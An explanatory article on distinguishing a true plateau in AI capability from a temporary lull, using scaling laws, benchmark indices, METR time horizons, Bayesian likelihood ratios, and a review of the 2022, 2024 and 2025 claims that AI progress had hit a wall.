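# How to tell a plateau in AI capability from a temporary lull

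## What is the difference between a plateau and a lull?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is growth in what the best systems can do, including the problems they solve, the length of the jobs they can finish unaided, and the range of subjects they handle. Commentators have announced the end of that growth more than once, usually because one closely watched measure had slowed while others kept rising. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), progress has continued past each predicted plateau so far, though nobody can rule out a real one.

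A plateau is a lasting period in which the best AI systems stop improving, or nearly stop, across many kinds of task, even though effort and resources keep growing. A lull is a temporary slowdown that ends without developers having reached the underlying limit. The two can look alike for months, perhaps years, because they differ in what happens afterwards. Anyone who wants to tell them apart sooner has to look for evidence that would be likely in a plateau but not in a lull.

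Not all writers use the words this way. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, warns governments about "plateaus" that he expects to be temporary, which are lulls under the stricter definition. The think tank CFG describes a scenario closer to a strict plateau, in which AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications.

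Two of the four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, also help illustrate the difference. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes all four and treats each as plausible. In "progress stalls", the AI of 2030 quickly does jobs that take people hours, but it remains unreliable and cannot robustly learn new skills. The historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. In "progress slows", gains continue at a lower rate, as they did in antibiotic discovery after the 1960s. This scenario fits neither definition neatly, because the slow period never ends and progress never quite halts. A forecaster who allows only for plateaus and lulls will have to classify it as one or the other.

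### How developers train models

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts with pretraining, a general stage in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport attributes the leaps of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 to pretraining larger models on more text. He adds that companies saw diminishing returns from this approach some time after GPT-4.

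Developers plan pretraining with scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its compute (the amount of calculation used in training). A November 2024 TIME article traced the idea to researchers at the Chinese firm Baidu, who showed in 2017 that more data and compute predictably improved image, speech and language systems. OpenAI coined the term in 2020. These formulas include diminishing returns. Roughly, each further cut of the same percentage in the reducible error requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so equal steps take more and more compute. A curve of error against spending should therefore flatten even when scaling is working as predicted.

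Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This suits coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to become clear.

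A reasoning model is one trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first prominent one, o1, in 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that the label is imprecise, because heavier reinforcement learning, more compute when answering and written-out reasoning steps all arrived within a few months of each other. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that most of the data best fit a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

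The same history can support a pessimistic argument. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning added to it. If the recent surge came mainly from reasoning, it may fade as that technology matures, and exponential growth would then last only as long as new breakthroughs continue.

### How researchers measure capability

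A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores cannot go above 100%, so if models keep improving on a benchmark, it eventually becomes saturated, meaning the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them.

Epoch AI tries to see past any single test with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), one score per model, which it computes from results on many benchmarks placed on a common scale. The technique behind such scales comes from educational testing and goes by the name of item response theory. Epoch AI gives the formula for a companion index of mathematics:

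*P*(model *i* answers question *j* correctly) = σ(*a<sub>j</sub>*(*θ<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>j</sub>*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) scores 150. Because easy and hard questions are on the same scale, the index can keep rising after models reach top scores on old tests, as long as someone keeps adding harder ones.

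METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more tangible unit, human working time. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of success against task length. Using 2025 data, Bengio and colleagues reported an 80% time horizon of about half an hour for software engineering, with a doubling time of about seven months. Models have since become too capable for METR's original tasks, so METR added much longer ones for its November 2026 update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

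Many arguments about ceilings depend on the shape of a curve. A sigmoid, or logistic curve, is an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. It steepens until its inflection point, at half the height of the ceiling, and then begins to flatten. Well before that point, it is nearly indistinguishable from a true exponential, so a steep rise so far is compatible with either.

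### Four meanings of "AI has slowed"

Claims of a plateau often concern a single input. Stanford's AI100 study, in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years, found in November 2026 that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) covered the study under a headline about scaling "running out of road". Yet the panel expects the next phase to draw on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, so capability could rise even as the method changes.

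People can also mistake a flat or lagging result on one test for a slowdown across the whole field. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of its four measures (the ECI, METR's 50% horizon and the mathematics index) but not in the fourth, which it built from WeirdML V2, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Anyone relying on WeirdML alone would have missed the acceleration. The other three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, so an observer who used only those might overrate it.

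Progress is still uneven in late 2026. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, argues that the length of real work tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from benchmarks imply. Both are serious objections to treating the steepest curve as the general rate of progress. But Naam's evidence still shows growth, though slower, and a weak result on one kind of task does not negate gains on another.

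A third meaning concerns releases. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) describes a deliberate slowdown of the kind that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed so that safety research could catch up. One product line can also stop improving while the company's other models get better. TIME noted that by November 2024 Anthropic had twice updated its medium-sized model, Sonnet, but not its largest, Opus, and that Sonnet had become the more capable of the two.

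Released models also don't necessarily mark the limit of what a company can build. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave outside evaluators access to data on unreleased models. Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible and cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even if growth had sped up only 1.3 times, a gap between public releases would be a poor guide to progress inside the company.

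Only the fourth meaning describes a general ceiling, in which no new model, released or unreleased, does anything new on any kind of task while developers keep adding resources. A single measure that keeps rising rules this out for now, unless the rise is an artefact, for instance because the test questions leaked into the training data.

### Technical and economic causes

Leicht distinguishes between progress that stops because the methods have reached their limits and progress that stops because nobody will pay for the next step. On the technical side, some researchers think that deep learning, or at least its application to language models, does not suit important future tasks, such as those that require more independent action. On the economic side, investors who see no profit may withdraw. Bengio and colleagues report that the largest training runs already cost about $500 million in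 compute, with projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. If revenue disappoints, companies may cut spending sharply, which would slow the fivefold yearly growth in training compute behind recent advances.

The practical difference is whether more money would restart progress. For example, engineers knew how to make airliners fly faster than 500 knots, and Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound for decades, but airlines could not make it profitable. A halt while spending is flat or falling does not meet the strict definition of a plateau, which requires resources to keep growing. It leaves open what the methods could have done with more funding.

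The two causes also reinforce each other. When each gain takes more compute than the last, this technical trend makes progress more expensive, which may drive investors away long before the technique is exhausted. Leicht expects either kind of stop to be temporary, because cheaper compute and better algorithms would eventually make investment attractive again. Progress could even resume abruptly, since hardware, energy supply and adoption would have kept growing in the meantime. His argument depends, as he says, on some progress still happening. It is persuasive for an economic halt. But if additional compute produced no gains at all, cheaper compute would not help, and the field would have to wait for a new method, whose timing is unpredictable.

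### Weighing a signpost

A signpost is an observation, named in advance, that is more likely under one hypothesis than under its rival. Its strength is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if there is a plateau divided by its probability if there is only a lull. Intelligence analysts call this principle diagnosticity. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, tells analysts in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* to discard any evidence that does not help distinguish the hypotheses, however striking it is.

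The arithmetic is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer sees a slowdown and thinks there is a 20% chance it is a plateau and an 80% chance it is a lull. The odds of a plateau are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Observation | Probability under a plateau | Probability under a lull | Likelihood ratio | The 20% becomes |
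|---|---|---|---|---|
| One old benchmark stays flat | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Fresh tests in several domains stay flat after a fivefold rise in compute | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 75% |
| The same fresh tests rise | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.42 | about 10% |

For the old benchmark, the new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, or a probability of 0.375/1.375 = 27%. The estimate changes only a little because a flat score is very likely under a plateau but also fairly likely without one. Flat results on the fresh tests multiply the odds by 12, to 3, which is a probability of 75%.

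The stronger signpost is strong almost entirely because a lull is given only a 0.05 chance of leaving the fresh tests flat. If that chance were one in five, the ratio would drop from 12 to 3 and the estimate would rise only to 43%. A sceptic and an optimist who disagree about such a result are therefore likely to be disagreeing about lulls: how often they happen, how broad they are, and whether they outlast a fivefold rise in compute, which takes about a year at the recent pace.

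Public disappointment is probably about as likely during a lull as during a plateau, so it does little to distinguish them. Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng analysed more than 1.2 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* reports that the share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pairs of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across the whole site, where newer and better models kept arriving, the share rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%, which suggests that users can stay about equally dissatisfied while models improve rapidly.

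Several properties push a signpost's likelihood ratio away from 1, and the most basic is that someone names it beforehand. Dhami (2019) lists this among the requirements of Heuer's method, which asks analysts to identify the indicators that would confirm or disconfirm a hypothesis in the future. With dozens of benchmarks in use, at least one will be flat at almost any moment, whether or not there is a lull, so picking out a flat one afterwards does little to distinguish a plateau from a lull.

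A signpost also needs a waiting time. GPT-4 came out 33 months after GPT-3, as Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told TIME, and it took about 100 times the compute. A flat year during that gap would have been almost no evidence of a plateau. But without a set waiting time, someone who believes a slowdown is only a lull can always ask for another six months. A reasonable waiting time depends on how long developers need to build and train the next substantially larger system, or to try out a new method.

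The measure must have room to rise. A model that scores 98% on a benchmark can gain at most two points, and possibly none if the answer key contains errors, so the score will stay flat however capable the next model is.

Finally, a signpost should not depend on the quantity that everyone already knows is slowing. If pretraining yields less, scores that depend mostly on pretraining will also flatten, and counting both would count the same evidence twice. You can multiply likelihood ratios only when the observations are independent under each hypothesis. Two unrelated old benchmarks, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise the invented 20% to 36%, but two that test much the same skill would raise it only to close to 27%.

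## Why were earlier slowdowns taken for a general ceiling?

Three announcements of a ceiling have drawn wide attention since 2022: an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in March 2022, news reports about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in November 2024, and the reaction to OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. Each had some good evidence. None held up as a claim about AI in general, though the people quoted were not always claiming that. The one real lull, in 2023 and early 2024, had ended before the most prominent talk of a wall.

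### Marcus's wall, March 2022

Every language model in this history uses deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus, who had founded two AI companies, argued that making these networks bigger would not produce AI that people could trust. The best-known language model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020.

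Marcus had evidence. Researchers at DeepMind (Google's sister company) and elsewhere had tested models larger than GPT-3 and found that scaling began to falter on measures of toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. A Google paper concluded that making models like GPT-3 bigger made them more fluent but no more trustworthy. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had also tested GPT-3. They gave it a story in which a thirsty person pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and it continued with the person drinking the mixture and dying. In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time, a program that worked by explicit operations on symbols beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1.

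Marcus's best argument was that the scaling laws measured how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as how well it understands them. Prediction could therefore keep improving, he argued, while understanding did not. The argument is sound, and it applies to any indicator of progress, whether optimists or pessimists cite it.

Marcus's essay is more careful than its title. He wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits", but his claim was about deep learning on its own. He recommended hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods, and said that for the first time in 40 years he felt some optimism about AI. Readers who concluded that AI as a whole had reached a ceiling went beyond what he wrote.

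A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, a much better deep-learning model trained with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3. If Marcus meant that the next increase in scale would bring little, he was wrong. Progress also varied across the four weak areas he listed. Reasoning improved enormously. Lovely (2025), in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, recounts that the best model of June 2023 barely beat chance on the hardest set of a test of PhD-level science questions, and that OpenAI's o1 passed human experts in September 2024. Toxicity was harder to reduce. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, listed it among the areas where o1 seemed to bring no improvement. Even if each of the early measurements was accurate, it was misleading to describe all four areas as facing a single wall.

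### The flat year after GPT-4

The lull shows up in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score described earlier. These are selected models from a table by Epoch AI:

| Release | Model | ECI | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
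| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 130.0 | none (fixes the scale) |
| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 135.8 | 132.2 to 139.3 |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |

The best score rose by 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which came out almost a year later. By GPT-4o, fourteen months after GPT-4, it had risen by 2.6 points, a rate of about 2 points a year, compared with 14 since September 2024. OpenAI's revisions of GPT-4 did not help. A June 2023 version scored 121.9, and the first GPT-4 Turbo scored 126.0. The uncertainty intervals are wide, and GPT-4's spans more than nine points, so the true gain over those fourteen months may have been several points or none. The end of the lull is much clearer than its depth, because o1-preview's interval lies entirely above GPT-4o's.

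An observer at the start of 2024 would have had decent grounds for suspecting a plateau. That observer could also have looked at other companies' models, which were improving quickly while the top score stayed the same. Google's PaLM 2-L scored 114.7 in May 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July, and Claude 3 Opus had matched GPT-4 by February 2024.

That pattern has two possible explanations. All AI developers may have been approaching the same ceiling, which GPT-4 reached first. Or OpenAI may have had a head start that took its rivals a year to close. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since, and that the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Either explanation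 could account for a long lead, so the length of GPT-4's lead alone doesn't show which is correct.

The deciding test was whether GPT-4's followers stopped at its level, and they did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed it in June 2024, and Anthropic's updated version scored 134.3 that October. Neither was a reasoning model. Between February and October 2024 the best non-reasoning score rose by 7.8 points, which would be about 12 a year if the point estimates are right (the October model's interval runs from 129.9 to 138.7, so they may not be). The lull seems to have been ending before OpenAI introduced its reasoning models in September, and o1 seems to have made the recovery much steeper.

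Limited hardware also contributed to the quiet period. During much of the flat year, nobody had yet tried an increase in compute as big as the last one. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI told TIME that a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would need up to a million graphics processors, the chips on which companies train AI. The largest known cluster, which Elon Musk had built in Memphis, had 100,000. Transformer, a newsletter on AI, describes the result as "a pause, not a halt" in the growth of pretraining, caused partly by the time even the richest companies needed to build data centres.

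### Orion, Gemini and Opus, November 2024

The news site The Information started the second alarm with a report on Orion, the model that OpenAI had been training as its next flagship. The site reported that the "basic building blocks" under products such as ChatGPT appeared to be improving more slowly, and that OpenAI was developing other techniques to make up for it. According to details quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May that Orion would probably be significantly better than the previous flagship. Employees who had used Orion said that it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. It was better at language and perhaps no better at coding.

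Hu and Tong (2024) then reported in a Reuters article, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, believed the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His view carried weight because he was an early champion of that approach. Sutskever called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and said the field was back in an age of discovery.

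Bloomberg then reported disappointing results at three companies, in an article that TechCentral republished. Two people familiar with Orion said it had fallen short of OpenAI's targets after an initial round of training ended in September. For example, it did poorly on coding questions unlike those in its training data. Three people said a forthcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. One person said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had scored better than the older Opus, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost.

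No outsider could check any of this, because the reports gave no scores and only compared unreleased models with their makers' hopes. The reports also gave many possible causes besides a fundamental limit. Hu and Tong mention hardware failures during training runs that take months, power shortages, and the exhaustion of easily accessible data. Bloomberg's sources partly blamed Orion's weakness at coding on a lack of coding data. Orion was also still in post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour, and OpenAI was unlikely to release it before early 2025.

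The claim grew as other writers passed it on. Axios (2024) wrote of fears that generative AI "might plateau out". The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* opened by stating that language model development seemed to have hit a ceiling and that the slowdown affected the whole industry. It added its own argument that open models, which anyone can download, had caught up with expensive proprietary ones, and that scores on MMLU, a popular exam, had converged.

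Models from different companies did converge. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's open Llama 3.1 scored 129.0 in July 2024, practically the same as GPT-4o. But by November, when people were concluding from this that the industry had stalled near GPT-4's level, o1-preview had been available for two months and scored about seven points more than either model. OpenAI's smaller o1-mini, released the same day as o1-preview, scored 136.6. The best available model was thus about ten points above GPT-4.

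Reports of the same trouble at three companies may have looked like three pieces of evidence, but they were closer to one because the companies all trained on much the same public text. A shortage of good data would have hurt all three companies' results whether or not there was another route to better models. A large new model is also fairly likely to miss its targets during a lull. The reports were strong evidence that pretraining was yielding less, but their likelihood ratio for the claim that AI had reached a ceiling was probably not much above 1.

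Altman replied on X that "there is no wall". Marcus told TIME that progress had continued for longer than he expected but that "now it seems like we are stuck". Neither offered data. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had co-written OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, told an interviewer that these are regularities rather than laws of the universe, and that he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain they would.

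Nearly everyone had money at stake. Platformer noted that Anthropic was reportedly raising billions at the time. Narayanan and his co-authors pointed out that Sutskever had reason to praise scaling while OpenAI needed capital, and reason to doubt it once he ran a start-up with far less computing power than its rivals. His change of mind may have been sincere, but it is weaker evidence than a disinterested expert's would be.

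Over the next few weeks, new results weakened the claim that AI had hit a wall. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a successor to o1, which set records on several difficult benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real faults in open-source software. Lovely reports that the top score had been 4.4% a year earlier and that o3 reached about 72%. These were OpenAI's own figures for a model that the public could not yet use. But François Chollet, who co-created the ARC-AGI benchmark and had harshly criticized claims about language models' abilities in mathematics, called o3 a genuine breakthrough.

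Outside evidence had already appeared in November, the same month as the stories about AI hitting a wall. METR compared AI agents (models that act over many steps with software tools) with human experts on new machine-learning research tasks. The agents did better when both had two hours. With more time, the median expert did better, although at eight hours the best agents still beat more than a third of the humans.

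OpenAI released Orion, one of the three disappointing models, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored higher than any earlier non-reasoning model but lower than o1. Google took the lead on Epoch AI's index in March with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.6. Anthropic's next Opus in the table is Claude Opus 4, released in May, which scored 143.0. All three companies had moved well beyond GPT-4 within seven months, mostly by supplementing pretraining with other methods.

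### GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users and commentators were disappointed. An earlier Interconnects essay, *Scaling realities*, had more or less predicted this. OpenAI's talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, had led the public to expect AGI in the form of a far better chatbot. But GPT-4 already handled ordinary chat well, and it was hard to say what a much better chat model would look like. The remaining gains were in reliability, which excites few people, and in agents, which most ChatGPT users had never tried.

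Newport drew the broader conclusion in his essay on whether AI would get much better than it already was. He granted that the tools were useful for programming, searching and handling large amounts of text, but he thought they were far from outdoing people at almost all intellectual tasks. He advised readers to ignore the industry's claims, at least for now.

The measurements were more favourable, though not spectacular. OpenAI's previous leading model for most purposes, o3, came out in April 2025. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 and o3 147.1, a gain of 2.9 points in under four months. That is 9 to 10 points a year, slower than the trend of 14. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 214 minutes, against 121 for o3, an increase of 77%. A doubling time of seven months would have given about 44% over the same interval. GPT-5 was therefore somewhat below trend on one measure and above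 it on the other. Two models are too few to fit a trend to, but neither measure suggests that progress had stopped.

Because of its name, people compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, and on this index it scored 23.8 points higher. That is a larger gain than the celebrated step to GPT-4, which was about 13 points above the 113.0 scored by the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The interval for GPT-3.5 is wide enough that the exact ratio between the two gains is uncertain.

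Few people experienced the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as one step. Nine other models held the top score in between, and after o1 no new leader beat the previous one by more than 2.5 points. Someone who had followed every release saw GPT-5 as a modest improvement on a model from that June.

Progress then continued at roughly its previous pace. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, a rise of 12.5 points in the ten months after GPT-5.

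### How a local slowdown became a general one

The most damaging mistake in these episodes was to treat a limit on one method as a limit on AI in general. Marcus's claim was about deep learning without symbols, and Sutskever's was about pretraining, but people often paraphrased them as claims about AI as a whole. Even Lovely, whose article argues that progress had not stalled, begins by saying that Sutskever had suggested advances in AI were slowing down. Yet readers of the Reuters report that quoted Sutskever could learn about both the problem and a way around it, because much of the report was about letting a model use more computing power while answering. Noam Brown, one of o1's developers, said in the report that 20 seconds of thinking had helped a poker program as much as making it 100,000 times larger, though poker is a narrow case and Brown worked for OpenAI.

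A result can also be disappointing because people expected too much. After talking to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, Sevilla had the impression that they had expected the new models to be able to write a PhD thesis. A model could fall well short of that and still be better than any before it.

Comparisons with GPT-4's debut have a similar defect. That model followed an unusually large increase in compute, and a smaller increase should produce a smaller improvement even if nothing has gone wrong. The reports also used different baselines, so a model could fall short in one comparison but not in the other. The Information's sources compared Orion's gain with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while Bloomberg's compared it with the jump from GPT-3.5, which had come out only months before GPT-4.

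Long gaps between releases also give a false impression of a ceiling, because outsiders see nothing while a company builds and trains. Narayanan and his co-authors partly explain the sudden change of mood in 2024 this way. GPT-4 had finished training more than two years before, and the story that its successors were merely late was losing credibility. Once one company admitted to difficulties, the others found it easier to do so, and o1 let them say they were switching methods rather than failing, so the mood could change without any new evidence about the limits of AI.

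GPT-5 shows that frequent releases can mislead too. When companies release models every few weeks, each improvement is easy to dismiss, and people may not notice how much the models have improved in total. A comparison over a fixed interval, such as the best model now against the best model a year ago, avoids both problems. It would have shown almost no gain in late March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, and a gain of about ten points that November, when headlines said progress had hit a wall.

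Public attention also lagged behind the data because most people judge AI by the tasks they give it. Lovely observes that few of them do graduate-level science, so they had no way to notice when models became good at it, but they still saw chatbots invent facts and fail to count the letters in "strawberry". Many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the weeks after its announcement. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal, WIRED and the New York Times ran headlines suggesting a slowdown.

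Some of the optimists' evidence was weak. Lovely's article originally cited a paper on AI and scientific research that MIT later retracted, and he has removed the reference. He also conceded that the gains of 2024 may have been smaller than the leap from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Ordinary users' impressions did reflect, in a sense, how much better AI had become for them. Narayanan and his co-authors consider the link between capability and practical usefulness extremely weak, because products take years to catch up with what models can do. If they are right, the public's impression that little has changed is poor evidence about capability but fairly good evidence about products.

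### What the doubters got right

On pretraining, the doubters were largely right and the companies' public statements were too optimistic. An Anthropic spokesperson told TIME in November 2024 that the company had seen no deviations from scaling laws. A month later Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, was more candid in a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2024). Clark said that the wall was real in a very narrow sense, because larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. He thought the broader claim of a wall was false, since developers could now also scale the compute that a model uses after training. Epoch AI's figures fit that distinction quite well. The best non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year, less than half as fast as the frontier has since reasoning models arrived.

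The most careful assessment from the time is an essay by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, published two days before OpenAI announced o3. They argued that "scaling as usual" had ended with GPT-4-class models, which had already used most of the readily available data, and that further scaling would need new ideas. But they did not conclude that scaling was over, because nobody outside the companies knew how many such ideas had already failed. For instance, training on YouTube's videos instead of their transcripts might help Google a lot or not at all.

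They then asked why companies had trained larger models and not released them. The training runs might have failed for technical reasons, the models might have been too unimpressive to sell, or their developers might still have been working to improve them. Only the last two explanations imply weak returns from size, and the news reports could not show which explanation applied.

They forecast that progress through reasoning would be less even and less predictable than progress through size. Reasoning should help most where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and coding, and least in areas such as writing. The uneven results of late 2026, with large gains on tasks that software can check but useless designs for new evaluations, roughly match this forecast.

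They also found that reasoning models did badly as agents. On their own test of reproducing the code behind research papers, the best agent using o1-mini scored 24%, against 38% with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They thought this was a relatively simple problem of prompting and training, though a pessimist could have taken it for a ceiling. They predicted that solving it might bring significant new abilities. METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5 as agents on software tasks suggest that they were right.

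Marcus's position has become harder to assess. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he described the 2022 essay as an argument about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That is one fair reading of the essay, and no benchmark result so far refutes that claim, but it is much safer than the claim in the title. AI could improve for another decade, by means Marcus did not foresee, without contradicting it. His 2024 remark that "we are stuck" was riskier, and o3 contradicted it within about a month. He deserves credit for saying early that scaling one ingredient would falter, but the failed prediction should also count against him.

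These false alarms don't show that the next one will also be false, because a real plateau would follow the same kind of record. People can call an alarm false only after progress has resumed, so until a ceiling arrives, every alarm old enough to judge will have been false. Amodei came close to arguing from this record in 2024, when he said that he had seen the story often enough to believe that scaling would probably continue, though he admitted that he had only inductive inference to go on.

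There have also been fewer independent tests than the number of alarms suggests. The alarms of 2024 and 2025 both rested on the suspicion that nothing would replace the gains from pretraining, and reinforcement learning for reasoning turned out to be the replacement in both cases. Counting those two alarms as one test leaves about two independent tests since 2022. In the second, the replacement was already on sale, in the form of o1, when the alarm began, so a useful first question about the next alarm is whether something comparable is already in use.

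## What do diminishing returns from pretraining show?

Scaling laws predict the shrinking gains from pretraining that skeptics noticed in 2024, so those gains are about equally likely whether or not there is a ceiling ahead. They would be evidence of a ceiling only if someone showed that they were smaller than the scaling laws predict or no longer useful, and nobody has yet shown either in public. For about two years, making models larger was a less efficient way to improve them than the alternatives. In 2026, pretraining at OpenAI began to improve quickly again.

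### What the formula predicts

A common form of scaling law is

*L* = *E* + *A*·*C*<sup>−*α*</sup>

*L* is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts text it did not see in training. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is low if the tokens that came next had high probabilities. *C* is the compute used in training. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term, *A*·*C*<sup>−*α*</sup>, is the reducible error. *A* sets its size, and *α* sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

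Suppose *α* is 0.05. Increasing compute tenfold then multiplies the reducible error by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts what is left by another 11%. The table applies this to a hypothetical model with an *E* of 0.5 and a reducible error of 0.4, assuming cost rises in proportion to compute.

| Compute | Cost of the run | Loss | Improvement | Improvement per extra $1 billion |
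|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.1 billion | 0.900 | | |
| 10 | $1 billion | 0.857 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
| 100 | $10 billion | 0.818 | 0.039 | 0.0043 |
| 1,000 | $100 billion | 0.783 | 0.035 | 0.0004 |

An extra dollar spent in the last step reduces error by less than a hundredth as much as one spent in the first, yet every model in the table fits the scaling law exactly. Halving the reducible error would take about a million times the compute.

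The law has no term for time, so yearly progress depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold rise takes about 1.4 years and the reducible error falls by 7.7% a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's total stock of compute grows only about 2.2-fold a year. If training runs grew at that rate, a tenfold rise would take 2.9 years and the error would fall by 3.9% a year. A chart of loss by date would then show progress slowing by half, although the law had not changed. Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow because investors prefer to spend in stages and look at the returns before going further, and because each further tenfold rise adds about a year between the start of a project and its product. That extra year also delays any test of the law that relies on the next big model.

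The value of *α* is uncertain. The figure of 0.05 comes from OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which left out *E* when it related loss to compute. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) included *E*, and its fit implies an exponent of about 0.15. With that exponent, a tenfold rise in compute would cut the reducible error by about 30%. Returns per dollar diminish under both estimates, but at quite different rates.

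### Three claims about a wall

People who say that scaling has hit a wall may mean that the scaling law no longer holds, that it holds but the next step costs too much, or that lower error has stopped bringing useful skills. Each claim needs different evidence.

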